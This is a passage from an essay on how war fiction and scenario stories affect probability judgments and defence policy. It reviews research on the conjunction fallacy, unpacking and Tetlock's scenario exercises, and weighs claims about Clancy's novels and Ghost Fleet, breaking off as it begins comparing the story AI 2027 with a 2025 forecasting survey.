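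The forecasters rated the diplomatic break with an invasion of Poland more than three times as likely as the break alone, at 0.47% compared with 0.14%. This ratio understates the inconsistency, because relations could also have collapsed over a spy scandal, Afghanistan or a shooting at sea. If only half of all possible breaks would have followed an invasion, a group that gave 0.14% to the break should have given 0.07% to the combination, and the actual estimate was nearly seven times that.

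The two sets of estimates can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. Neither event happened in 1983, and one year without them isn't enough to tell whether 0.14% or 0.47% was the better forecast. The students who saw only the flood may have forgotten about earthquakes. In that case the scenario supplied a cause they had missed, and the sensible response would have been to raise their estimate for floods from any cause to at least 3.1%. This supports the imagination claim, but readers go wrong when they give one story the combined probability of every route to the same outcome.

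Expertise does little to prevent this error. Tversky and Kahneman also asked 103 doctors which symptoms a patient with a blood clot in the lung would probably have. Shortness of breath is typical of the condition, while partial paralysis is not. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of the doctors' answers ranked a typical and an untypical symptom together as more probable than the untypical one alone. When the researchers pointed out the error to another group of doctors who had made it, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended it.

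### Why a plausible cause raises the estimate

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it much easier to judge how likely a diplomatic break would be if Soviet troops entered Poland than to judge how likely it is that both events will happen. Their answer to the easier question is "quite likely", which then acts as an anchor and raises their answer to the harder one.

They checked this with a question about health. Students estimated what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave the second group a higher figure than the first, which is impossible because the second group is part of the first. Those who made this error put the second group at 45% on average. Other students, who estimated what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, answered 59% on average. The gap suggests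 that the students who erred hadn't simply answered that question instead, but it may well have influenced them.

Adding a second event makes a scenario seem more probable mainly when the two events seem connected. In another version, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen "Mr. F." was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the question paired Mr. F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated "Mr. G.", the share fell to 29%.

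A cause seems to raise an estimate most when it explains the outcome well, is fairly likely and would not have come to mind unprompted. Tversky and Kahneman told students about a secretive businessman who had a smuggling conviction and was under police investigation. Of the possible findings listed, 23% of students rated "killed one of his employees" as more likely than drug addiction. That rose to 50% when the item added "to prevent him from talking to the police", although the motive excludes murders committed for any other reason. The smaller effect for oil fits this pattern, because people who imagine Americans burning 30% less oil will think of high prices unprompted.

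This is awkward for FICINT because those three conditions nearly describe what its writers try to produce. They look for a development that would explain a defeat, that research shows to be feasible and that the reader has overlooked. Even when they do this honestly and well, the reader can come away thinking the development is more probable than it is.

Later research suggests that a detail can make a story seem more probable by fitting it well, even if the detail itself isn't very likely. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* (Tentori, 2020) describes an experiment in which people chose the most probable of three statements about M., which were that M. is Swiss, that M. is Swiss and can ski, and that M. is Swiss and has a driving licence. Most participants thought a Swiss person was more likely to have a licence than to ski, but that being Swiss was better evidence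 of skiing. Of those who broke the conjunction rule by choosing a combined statement, 79% chose the one about skiing. Similarly, readers of a war novel will probably feel that a drone swarm slipping past the jammers makes an attack more convincing, and hardly notice the sailors' mobile phones, even though the phones are the likelier detail.

### Picturing an outcome

A story may change an estimate without giving a cause for the event. In Carroll (1978), *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated Carter more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely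 to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game.

Some of the students also had to explain how the outcome came about, but their predictions did not differ from those of students who had only imagined it. Carroll concludes that an event seems more likely once it is easier to picture. This mechanism differs from the anchoring on causes in the Istanbul experiment, and both could affect someone reading a novel. However, the effect did not appear when the football group predicted the team's win-loss record, perhaps because a mental picture influences a general impression of success more easily than an estimate of the number of wins.

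The availability heuristic is the tendency to judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it by asking students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel. The median answer was 13.4. Other students estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, and their median was 4.7, even though these words include all the seven-letter words ending in "ing". The first group gave higher estimates because words ending in "ing" are much easier to think of.

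*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, by Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, summarises several other studies with the same result as Carroll's. In 1982 Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime, and participants came to believe more strongly that the event they had imagined could happen to them. Homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were also more likely to subscribe when a company offered it. The cable result concerns behaviour, so it is more relevant to fiction's influence than to its accuracy.

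Sherman and colleagues find that imagining an event can also make it seem less likely if the event is hard to picture. Nobody seems to have tested this with military fiction, but a reader who tries and fails to picture a procurement dispute stopping a targeting system may conclude that it won't happen. This is worrying because some real problems are harder to visualise than a swarm of drones over a harbour. The problem behind the Minab strike was a database that nobody had updated since 2019, and the dispute with Anthropic was over a clause in a software contract.

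### Taking an event apart

The wording of a question can change a probability estimate even when it adds no story. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, and that "unpacking" a description into its parts usually raises the estimate. People asked for the chance that someone died of "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" tend to give a higher figure than people asked only about "natural causes", though the two phrases mean the same thing.

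In the theory, each description has a level of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against its alternative A is

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s is the support. Take an invented case in which "a war over Taiwan by 2035" has a support of 2 in an officer's mind and "no war" has 8. The officer's estimate is 2/10, or 20%. A colleague then rephrases the war as "an invasion, a blockade that escalates, a collision between warships, or any other route to war". If the list doubles its support to 4, the estimate becomes 4/12, or 33%, although the officer has learned nothing new about China.

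The effect works in both directions. If the colleague had instead listed ways peace might last, and so doubled the support for peace to 16, the estimate would have fallen to 2/18, or 11%. War novels unpack only the hypothesis of war, and few people write thrillers in which a trade deal, a change of leadership or caution prevents one.

However, unpacking may improve judgments by reminding people of real possibilities. The experiments show only that the two answers disagree, so it is hard to say which one is mistaken. Macchi and colleagues also found an exception to the effect in 1999. When some people judged the probability that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, and others judged the probability of the reverse, the two averages added up to less than 100%.

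### Tetlock's scenario exercises

To reduce overconfidence, scenario consultants ask client companies to imagine a wider range of futures and build a full story about the forces that could lead to each. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected political experts' forecasts for many years, tested whether considering more possibilities in this way improves forecasts by comparing experts' estimates with events. He had the experts work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and about Japan's economy. The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results on Econlib (2006).

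Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%, because thinking about each outcome had made all of them seem more likely. Tetlock describes how a vague idea like "Canada breaks up" turns into a sequence in which Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces try to stay with Ontario, and Alberta explores closer ties with the United States. Each picture is vivid, and keeping the other possibilities in mind becomes tiring.

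The experts also became less accurate, because they raised their estimates for things that didn't happen. "Foxes", Tetlock's name for open-minded experts who draw on many ideas, were the worst affected when they forecast within their own specialty. In most of his research, foxes forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain events with one big theory. Here the hedgehogs were less affected because they dogmatically dismissed the odd scenarios and didn't change their estimates.

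*Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) supports this account of the hedgehogs. It reports that experts who are strongly committed to a general law of history, and who like settled explanations, are more likely to reject suggestions that history nearly went another way. The same stubbornness would presumably make them less likely to be misled by a bad war novel, but also less likely to learn from a good one.

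The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence against scenarios than the total of 158%, which is wrong for mutually exclusive outcomes whatever happens in Quebec. Accuracy depends on what happened, and any exercise that makes people take change more seriously will look bad when nothing changes, as when Canada stayed together. Quebec came within about one percentage point of voting for sovereignty in 1995, and if slightly more people had voted yes, the imaginative foxes might have looked accurate.

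Of these experiments, Tetlock's comes closest to what defence ministries do with fiction. The participants were experts in politics who worked with developed stories and considered several futures. A staff that reads three novels with different endings to the same Taiwan crisis could easily make the same mistake and judge each ending 50% likely. Reading a wider selection of stories would not by itself prevent this, although it is often recommended as the safeguard against taking any one story too seriously.

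### Whether "probable" means probable

The most famous demonstration of the conjunction fallacy is about a woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear protests. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

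*The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) argues that many of these people reasonably took "probable" to mean something other than mathematical probability, so they weren't making a mistake about probability. The question comes with a description of Linda, and people expect what they are told to be relevant. If "probable" had only its mathematical meaning, the description would be useless, since no fact about Linda could make the combination more likely than one of its parts. So people look for a meaning that makes the description useful, such as "plausible". One dictionary lists "credible" among the meanings of "likely", with "a credible story" as its example.

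Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 of them broke the conjunction rule. The students then explained the problem to an imaginary person who didn't know the German word for "probability". Only seven of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical. The most common were "possibility" and "correspondence" (how well the job fitted Linda). Another 20 students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were feminist bank tellers. None of them broke the rule, and all but one of their 55 paraphrases of "frequency" were mathematical.

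A bet avoids the difficulty because the payout depends on what happens, not on how well a description fits. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 students which statement about Linda they would rather bet $10 on, 56% picked the feminist bank teller, well below 85% but still a majority. They also offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice appeared within 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. About 65% of those playing for real money preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red, even though the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so can never win when the shorter one loses.

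Later researchers designed bets to rule out other possible misunderstandings, such as taking "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", or "and" to mean "or". *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (Sides, Osherson and colleagues, 2002) used unambiguous statements and found errors just as common with bets as with questions about probability. *A Different Conjunction Fallacy* (Bonini, Tentori and Osherson, 2004) still found frequent errors, even though the instructions said that both events had to happen for the bettor to win. After reviewing more than thirty years of such studies, Tentori concludes that misreadings somewhat inflated the original error rates, but that a suitable scenario can still produce errors in more than half of judgments.

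On balance, the conjunction fallacy is real, though the 85% figure from the Linda problem exaggerates it. Hertwig and Gigerenzer's objection is weaker against the Istanbul experiment. The forecasters there gave percentages, which are hard to interpret as ratings of plausibility. Those who judged "a diplomatic break" on its own also hadn't read about an invasion, so they couldn't have taken the phrase to mean "a break without an invasion."

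But the ambiguity they identified is a practical problem for anyone who uses fiction in planning. A colonel who finishes *White Sun War* and calls it "quite probable" may mean that the characters behave sensibly and one event follows from another. A story can fit that description and still have only a 1% chance of happening. If the remark reaches someone deciding how many missiles to buy, that person may mistake it for a forecast.

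### What has reduced the error

Tversky and Kahneman found that small changes to their heart attack question made a large difference.

| Form of the question | Share of students who broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Percentages of the men surveyed | 65% |
| The same, after estimating the percentage over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| The same, after estimating the number over 55 | 11% |

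Thinking about 100 individual men makes it fairly obvious that the men over 55 who have had heart attacks are only some of the men who have had them. Hertwig and Gigerenzer list earlier studies in which switching to frequencies cut errors by 4 to 50 percentage points. They attribute part of the improvement to the form of the answer, because people who write down estimates make fewer errors than people who rank statements.

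They also reduced errors by asking students to rate how typical Linda was of each category before ranking the probabilities. Students who did so broke the rule 59% of the time, compared with 88% of those who didn't. Among students who thought aloud, the figures were 27% and 82%. Once students had said that Linda seemed like a feminist, they could apparently treat probability as a separate question.

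A military staff could use all of these methods. Before reading the novel about the autonomous boats and the frigate, they could write down the chance that such boats will sink a warship by 2030, from any cause. Afterwards they could say how convincing they found the story, and only then picture 1,000 versions of the next few years. They could count the versions in which autonomous boats sink a warship, and then how many of those have it happening in harbour, at night, after the jammers fail. Seeing the two counts side by side makes it hard to overlook that the second can't be larger than the first. If the first count implies a higher chance than they wrote down before reading, the staff should be able to name the overlooked cause that justifies the increase.

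Statistical training does not reliably prevent the conjunction error. In one version of the Linda problem, where people could compare the two statements directly, only 36% of social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error. When separate groups each saw one statement, statistical training made no difference. People who know the conjunction rule still need to notice that it applies, and someone reading a single novel has no other version of the story to compare it with.

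Training in forecasting has done better. According to *Better forecasting*, a chapter on Jason Collins's website, researchers running a four-year forecasting project gave participants less than an hour of training a year in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The chapter calls this a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their decisions. The scenario training told people to examine their assumptions, identify what drives events and consider the best and worst cases, much as a scenario consultant would. It also told them to make their probabilities add up to 100%, a step Tetlock's experts missed.

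### From a sentence to a novel

These experiments can't show how much a novel changes a reader's judgment. Tversky and Kahneman say they constructed their problems to produce errors, so the results don't measure how often people make such errors in ordinary life. The texts in Istanbul were one sentence long and had no characters. A 400-page novel could have a stronger effect because a reader spends days imagining its events, or a weaker one because the reader knows it is fiction. The participants also answered at once, whereas an officer may read a novel years before making a decision it could affect.

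A novel can also show how plans fail, which a two-clause scenario is too short to do. Cole and Singer's rules for FICINT require plans that go wrong, and a chapter in which a cyberattack fails because somebody had replaced a router may remind readers how many other things can break. A good war novel may therefore lead readers to overestimate the likelihood of its own plot, but also make them less prone to underestimate the chance of failure in general.

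Detail can make a forecast more useful. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a forecast of 6–9% inflation may be more useful than one of 3–12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. They also accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set limits on its probability. A harbour commander who reads a story in which jammers fail can test the real ones without believing that the rest of the story is likely.

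## What fiction does to readers and to policy

A story can change what people do without changing how probable they think its events are. A senator who doubted that the Soviet Union would invade could still use a novel about an invasion to argue for a new weapon. Survey experiments provide some evidence of such influence, but they have tested fiction only in small doses. Anecdotes about officials involve whole novels and films, but they rarely show whether the fiction changed what the officials did.

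### Science fiction and "killer robots"

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents complain that the phrase draws on fears from films like *The Terminator*. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, as they explain on the website Good Authority. They asked people which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that they would have science fiction in mind, and half answered it afterwards. The researchers also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" changed people's attitudes.

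Neither the phrase nor the order of the questions made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, especially if they were asked about films first. But when respondents explained their fears in their own words, most gave moral or tactical reasons and few mentioned science fiction.

The finding about fans is hard to interpret. Fans chose to watch robot films, so they may differ from other people in ways that also affect their views on weapons. Fans who answered the film questions first were more opposed to the weapons, and this is better evidence that stories matter to them because the researchers controlled the order of the questions. However, these fans were only a small part of the sample.

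The experiment's treatment was also very mild. Asking people whether they have seen *The Terminator* is likely to affect them much less than showing them the film, let alone having an officer spend a week reading a 400-page novel. The result counts against the idea that a scary phrase explains public opposition, but it provides little evidence about what a whole story can do.

In an earlier survey, Carpenter also found that the label made no difference to support for a ban campaign, although it seemed to affect media coverage. A phrase from fiction might therefore influence editors more than the public.

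Support for autonomous weapons does rise, however, when a survey presents them as more necessary, as Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, explains in Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016). War novels often make weapons seem necessary by putting likeable characters in danger and having a new weapon save them. If Horowitz's result carries over to fiction, the weapon's role in the plot could affect readers' opinions more than its name does. Researchers could test this by giving readers two versions of a story, one in which the drone saves the crew and one in which the crew would have survived without it.

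In later surveys about AI more generally, Brewer and colleagues (2022) and Nader and colleagues (2022) both found that watching science fiction predicts people's attitudes to AI. Again, people choose what they watch, so a correlation can't show that the films came before the attitudes. For planners, beliefs about what will happen matter more than general approval or fear. *Learning From Fiction* (2009), a review of psychological research, argues that stories can affect which developments in a new technology people think most likely, and how heavily they weigh its different risks.

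### Synthetic experiences

In *Synthetic Experiences* (2017), the political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave theorize that fiction might influence foreign policy because an absorbing story leaves impressions that work much like memories, which they call synthetic experiences. This differs from the usual assumption that readers keep the facts in a novel and discard the rest. Someone who has read several submarine thrillers has, in a sense, memories of serving on a submarine. According to the extracts in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018), these impressions can even displace facts, because a story can make an unprecedented event feel natural.

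If the theory is right, a story's influence doesn't depend on its accuracy. Daniel and Musgrave's example is the television series *24*, in which torture works. The series affected American military interrogators so strongly that officials unsuccessfully asked the producers to show torture failing.

In *Popular Culture Matters* (2019), Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues debated Daniel and Musgrave's theory with them. David Sylvan objected that people who read Tom Clancy's thrillers may have chosen them because they already agreed with them. He added that people who spend many hours playing video games almost never come to think the real world works like the game. Valerie Hudson was more sympathetic, but doubted that anyone could trace one story's effect on someone who has absorbed many contradictory ones. She noted that decades of research have not settled whether violent films and pornography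 change behaviour. Daniel and Musgrave had themselves written that any one text's influence would probably be slight in aggregate.

They replied with a comparison to dark matter, which physicists can't see but need in order to explain why galaxies don't fly apart. They also said they had deliberately chosen a hard case, since sceptics would least expect popular fiction to matter to top government officials on questions of war. Kathleen Brennan, another contributor, thought the case was too easy, because Clancy was a bestselling author and already a favourite of the conservatives in power.

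Brennan's objection seems right. High-level security policy is a hard place to find fiction's influence, but Clancy is the first author anyone would check. The comparison with dark matter also needs more evidence than Daniel and Musgrave have given. Physicists measured how galaxies rotate and found that visible matter couldn't account for it. The equivalent would be a decision that briefings, interests and budgets couldn't explain, and the Clancy case doesn't include one. Biegon, Ølgaard and Watts (2026) find in *Interrogating the imaginary turn* that research on shared visions of future war has largely neglected method, so this weakness is not limited to Daniel and Musgrave.

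### What Reagan watched and read

President Ronald Reagan features in two of the best-known stories about fiction and policy. Harms's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fiction* tells the popular version of the first. In the summer of 1983, Reagan watched *WarGames*, worried that hackers could do real damage, and ordered a security review. The answer was, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." In September 1984, he signed National Security Decision Directive 145, on protecting the government's computers and communications.

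This is a fairly good case for influence. The order of events fits, and Reagan asked about the weakness the film had shown him. But the reply suggests that somebody in the government already understood the problem. The film may only have prompted the president to ask a question his experts were ready to answer, which would still be useful. Drafts or memos from before June 1983 would show how far the work had got without him. Harms is a novelist who published the essay on the day his own book about AI came out, so he has an obvious incentive to favor the story.

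Another case involving Reagan is Clancy's *Red Storm Rising*, a novel about a war between NATO and the Soviet bloc. In October 1986 he met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik, where they seriously discussed abolishing nuclear weapons but failed to agree. Within hours he telephoned the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, and recommended the novel. Milmo (2015), in *Ronald Reagan 'prepared for historic Cold War meeting by reading Tom Clancy thriller'*, quotes a secret memo in which her adviser Charles Powell wrote that Reagan thought the book gave "an excellent picture of the Soviet Union's intentions and strategy". SBS, the Australian broadcaster, reports that British officials left the remark out of the official record and put it in a separate note for a few senior people.

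The memo is good evidence that Reagan read and admired the book. The book's effect on his policy is much less clear, because writers have credited it with opposite effects, which weakens both explanations. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money, the historian Benjamin Griffin thinks it gave Reagan some of his confidence in proposing to abolish nuclear weapons, since NATO holds out in the novel without them. Milmo suggests that it added to his suspicion of Gorbachev, because the novel's Soviet leader makes a generous offer of arms cuts while secretly preparing for war.

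Reagan also held both attitudes before the book appeared. He had called for making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" in March 1983, in the speech that launched his missile defence programme, and he had distrusted Soviet leaders for decades. Roberts (2014), in *Fightin' Words*, quotes the historian Andrew Bacevich, who argues that Clancy shared Reagan's worldview and made it seem real. This is Sylvan's objection applied to a single reader. The facts about the proposal are also uncertain. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation, in *Prime Ministerial Private Office files* (2015), finds it impossible to reconcile the British and American records of the call about what Reagan had offered.

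*The Good Guys Win* (Griffin, 2018) argues more broadly that westerns, science fiction and Clancy's thrillers together helped Reagan put information in context, imagine the near future and explain himself to the public. This argument is easier to accept because a lifetime of stories could have helped him in these ways even if no single book changed a decision.

If Reagan did rely on *Red Storm Rising* to understand Gorbachev, it misled him. In December 1987 the two leaders signed a treaty abolishing a class of nuclear missiles, and no surprise attack followed. Milmo reports that Clancy's picture of NATO strategy came mainly from a naval board game that anyone could buy. That may explain why experts admired his ships and aircraft, but Clancy could not have learned from it what the Soviet leadership wanted.

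Members of Congress used Clancy more openly. Senator Dan Quayle cited *Red Storm Rising* to show the value of anti-satellite weapons. Engelsberg Ideas' *Fiction for a future war* quotes him as saying that people read the novels "as the real thing". Another member, arguing for a bill to help American shipping, said the novel probably had "more impact than all the charts and graphs we could pull together", according to Lawyers, Guns & Money. These speeches show that politicians thought a thriller would persuade their colleagues, but not that it changed anyone's vote or that Quayle had doubted the weapon before he read the book.

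### The claims for *Ghost Fleet*

More effects have been claimed for Singer and Cole's novel than for any of Clancy's. Engberg-Pedersen's *Martial Aesthetics* (2023) reports that more than 75 military and government organisations, including the White House, the CIA, NATO and the Australian parliament, wanted to hear from the authors. The novel is also on US military reading lists, according to Defense One. According to New Lines Magazine's *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military*, the authors say the novel was followed by three government investigations into military weaknesses, changes to training, testimony before Congress, and a $3.6 billion programme of uncrewed ships named after the book.

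The ship programme is the most impressive claim but the weakest evidence of influence. The Pentagon did run a project called Ghost Fleet Overlord, which adapted commercial ships to sail without crews. But sailors were calling mothballed warships a "ghost fleet" long before 2015, which is where the novel got its title, and it is an obvious name for ships with nobody on board. Even if officials took the name from the novel, that wouldn't show that the novel led them to start the programme. The $3.6 billion figure comes from the authors' public statements. It would count as evidence of influence only if a budget document showed the sum and a planning document from before the decision showed that the novel was a reason for it.

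The investigations would be better evidence of fiction's influence on policy, because an inquiry has terms of reference and somebody has to request it. A letter asking auditors to look for sabotaged microchips because of a scene in a novel would be hard to explain except by the novel's influence.

In a 2025 interview, Singer and Cole said that useful fiction had helped make the case for "literally billion-dollar investments that wouldn't have been approved otherwise". They didn't name the investments, and they couldn't easily know what a committee would have approved without the story. They have worked with more than 60 partners, including every US military service, and such claims help them sell their work. Their repeat business suggests that officers find the stories useful for something, perhaps for winning arguments they had already decided to make.

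| Case | Best evidence | Missing evidence | Strength of the case that policy changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* and the 1984 directive | Reagan reportedly asked about hacking after seeing the film | What officials were already drafting | Fair |
| *Red Storm Rising* and Reykjavik | Powell's memo of Reagan's praise | Any link to what Reagan proposed | Weak |
| Clancy in Congress | Speeches that cite the novels | A changed vote | Weak |
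| *Ghost Fleet* and the investigations | The authors' statements | The requests for the inquiries | Weak, but easy to check |
| *Ghost Fleet* and the uncrewed ships | A shared name | A reason for the spending | Very weak |

The armed forces can also influence fiction. Brennan cites research showing that the US Defense Department supported more than 800 feature films between 1911 and 2017. Singer and Cole recently finished *Task Force Talon*, a novel for the US Army that teaches lessons from the Army's own field manual, so any soldiers it persuades are accepting what the Army already believed.

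### Defining a problem without judging the odds

In *The Wrath of Khong* (2024), Bryony Slaughter, a US Air Force space officer, studied how science fiction from the cheap magazines of roughly 1929 to 1956 affected early American military policy on space. She breaks this influence into parts using a method from the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, who studied how leaders use historical comparisons, such as calling a crisis "another Munich". A comparison can help leaders define the situation, judge what is at stake, choose a policy, estimate its chances of success, decide whether it is morally right, and see the dangers of the alternatives.

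Slaughter applied this list to three themes in the stories: space as a frontier, nuclear apocalypse, and human spaceflight. She concludes that all three helped policymakers define the situation, choose policies and judge what was right, and that two of them also warned of the dangers of other options. None helped them assess the stakes or the chances of success.

This is plausible. Munich has a known outcome, so a leader can at least argue about the consequences of appeasement, even if the comparison is a bad one. A story about a moon base has only the outcome its author chose. Thinking of space as a frontier leads an official to consider explorers, settlers and rivals, but doesn't help them judge whether a particular rocket will work or is worth the money.

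Slaughter's study is an interpretation of history, and it can't fully separate the stories' influence from that of the culture they came from. Americans had been talking about frontiers long before the magazines existed, so writers and officials could both have taken the idea from the Old West. She does show that people at the time expected appeals to the imagination to win support that argument couldn't. In 1954 R.C. Truax, a Navy rocket specialist, told a symposium on space travel headlined by Arthur C. Clarke that there was no overwhelming rational reason to send a rocket to the moon, so supporters would have to "fire the imaginations" of the public.

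A story can define a situation for a group only if most of the group knows the story. Hudson recalls that the Pentagon screened *The Battle of Algiers*, a film about the French war in Algeria, in 2003 because so few officers had seen it. Audiences have since spread across many more films and series. A military reading list partly solves this problem by giving officers a common set of stories, but they then also share the gaps in those stories, such as the weak reasons for war that Jacobsen found in *Ghost Fleet*.

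### Heeded warnings and inspired inventions

A story can look like a wrong prediction because people heeded its warning, or like a correct one because it inspired the invention it described. Writers tend to claim credit in both cases.

Years of peace are poor evidence that a warning was correct if the event it warned of was always unlikely. Suppose an attack had a 5% chance of happening and a fix inspired by a novel made it impossible. There was a 95% chance that nothing would have happened anyway, so the novel probably prevented nothing. If the fix only halved the danger, the probability that it prevented an attack, given that none came, is 0.025 ÷ 0.975, or about 2.6%. The fix may still have been worthwhile as insurance.

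The same method works for inventions. If a weapon had a 60% chance of appearing by a certain date without the story and an 80% chance with it, the story is responsible for a quarter of the cases in which the weapon appears (20 ÷ 80). The other three quarters would have counted as correct predictions even without the story's influence.

Nobody knows these percentages in real cases, but dated documents can rule out some claims. In *The Riddle of the Sands* (1903), by Erskine Childers, two yachtsmen discover a German plan to invade England across the North Sea. The novel may have made Britain's northern naval bases easier to justify in public, but it didn't start the policy. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* reports that it "apparently" helped convince Winston Churchill, as head of the Admiralty, to move the navy to northern bases. Churchill didn't take charge of the Admiralty until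 1911, and Childers noted in a postscript dated March 1903 that the government had already chosen a site on the Forth for a North Sea base while the book was at the printers.

To tell a heeded warning from a mistaken one, an investigator would also need evidence about the enemy. Captured plans or opened archives might show that it had intended the attack. A failed attempt would be stronger evidence, for example if hackers tried the route described in a novel and found it closed. The investigator could also compare potential targets. If five navies share a weakness and only two fix it, attacks on the other three would support the warning. If nobody attacks any of the five, the author was probably wrong, or at least early.

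An invention is useful evidence of a story's foresight if people who had never read the story built the same thing at about the same time. Slaughter quotes Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a founder of modern rocketry, who credited Jules Verne with sowing the first seeds of his idea. Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk, who own the rocket companies Blue Origin and SpaceX, also grew up on science fiction and have spent billions on making it real. Verne gets some credit for the ambition, but the travellers in his moon novel leave Earth in a shell fired from a giant cannon, a method that the people he inspired went on to prove wrong.

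Authors could avoid most of this confusion by stating their forecasts in advance. Singer and Cole could have put the chance of a microchip attack by 2030 at, say, 20% if the Pentagon kept buying untested chips and 5% if it tested them. A judge would then score only the figure whose condition came true. It would also help to separate events that readers can bring about, such as an order for uncrewed ships, from those they can't, such as the fall of the Chinese Communist Party, because only the second kind cleanly tests foresight.

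### Does useful fiction promote war?

Anders Engberg-Pedersen accepts that *Ghost Fleet* has been influential and thinks this is the problem. In *Martial Aesthetics* he calls fiction of this kind a "not-too-subtle propaganda tool for increased militarization". He argues that it frightens readers into acting early, offers no solution except war and better weapons, and doesn't imagine foreign societies in any credible detail. In an interview that *The war and the future, fictional or not* (2022) quotes in rough translation from the Danish, he adds that the novel helps create a "threat picture" that politicians can use to raise money for rearmament.

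Engberg-Pedersen (2023) also argues, in *The Best of All Possible Wars*, that borrowing the language of art makes war seem noble and desirable instead of a last resort. He mainly criticizes "military design", a planning method that encourages officers to think of themselves as creative artists. The criticism fits the novels less well, since *Ghost Fleet* opens with thousands of American deaths and the loss of Hawaii, which hardly make war look attractive.

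The novel *Ghost Fleet* makes war look inevitable. In a 2015 post with the same title, the political scientist Robert Farley wrote that Singer and Cole fully accept the idea that the international system makes conflict inevitable and makes the details of why states fight incidental. A reader who accepts that idea has little reason to support negotiations, however horrible the war in the book is.

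Singer and Cole faced a harsher version of the charge from a Chinese officer, who wrote in a review of their novel for a military college that they wanted to justify an American build-up in order to start a war with China. They answered that the war in the book neither starts nor ends well for the United States. More broadly, they argue that a frightening story exposes weaknesses in time to fix them.

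Their reply answers the accusation that they want a war, but not Engberg-Pedersen's complaint about fear, since a story about losing to China is a strong argument for a military build-up. The broader defence, that exposing a weakness need not be militaristic, is better, because testing microchips and securing networks would make the United States safer without threatening anyone.

The authors themselves say, though, that those repairs haven't happened, and they call the state of American cyber defence "catastrophic". The successes they claim include uncrewed ships and billion-dollar investments. If their account is accurate, *Ghost Fleet* has done more to help the armed forces buy things than to get them to fix the weaknesses it depicted. This partly supports Engberg-Pedersen, although some of that money may have gone on repairs.

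The Chinese review matters whatever the authors intended. Jacobsen notes that supporters of military fiction value its ability to introduce controversial ideas without seeming threatening, and to "steal past those watchful dragons", in C.S. Lewis's phrase. American readers may let these ideas pass unchallenged while Chinese readers study them closely. If Chinese officers take a novel on American reading lists as a sign of American intentions, they may arm in response and make the war it depicts more likely. One hostile review is weak evidence that this has happened.

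Neither side has measured how *Ghost Fleet* affects its readers. Engberg-Pedersen infers the effect from the text, and Singer and Cole infer it from their invitations and contracts. Researchers could randomly assign officers to read an excerpt from the novel, a plain report on the same weaknesses, or a story in which diplomats head off the war. They could then ask the officers how likely war with China is, how valuable talks are, and how to divide a fixed budget between new weapons and repairs, and ask again six months later. If Engberg-Pedersen is right, the excerpt should raise the expected chance of war and shift money towards weapons more than the report does, whereas if Singer and Cole are right, the extra money should go to repairs.

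## Fiction compared and combined with other forecasting methods

Planners who give up fiction still have to use another method, so fiction's record needs comparing with those of the alternatives. Direct comparisons are rare because people seldom use both fiction and another method to forecast the same events.

### A story and a survey about 2025

The closest thing to a direct comparison is between *AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025, and a survey that AI Digest, a website about AI progress, had launched a few months earlier. The survey asked people to forecast how far AI would get by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 421 people took part, most of whom had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The story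 and the survey overlap on two subjects.

| Measure | Story | Survey median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | Not asked | 74.5% |
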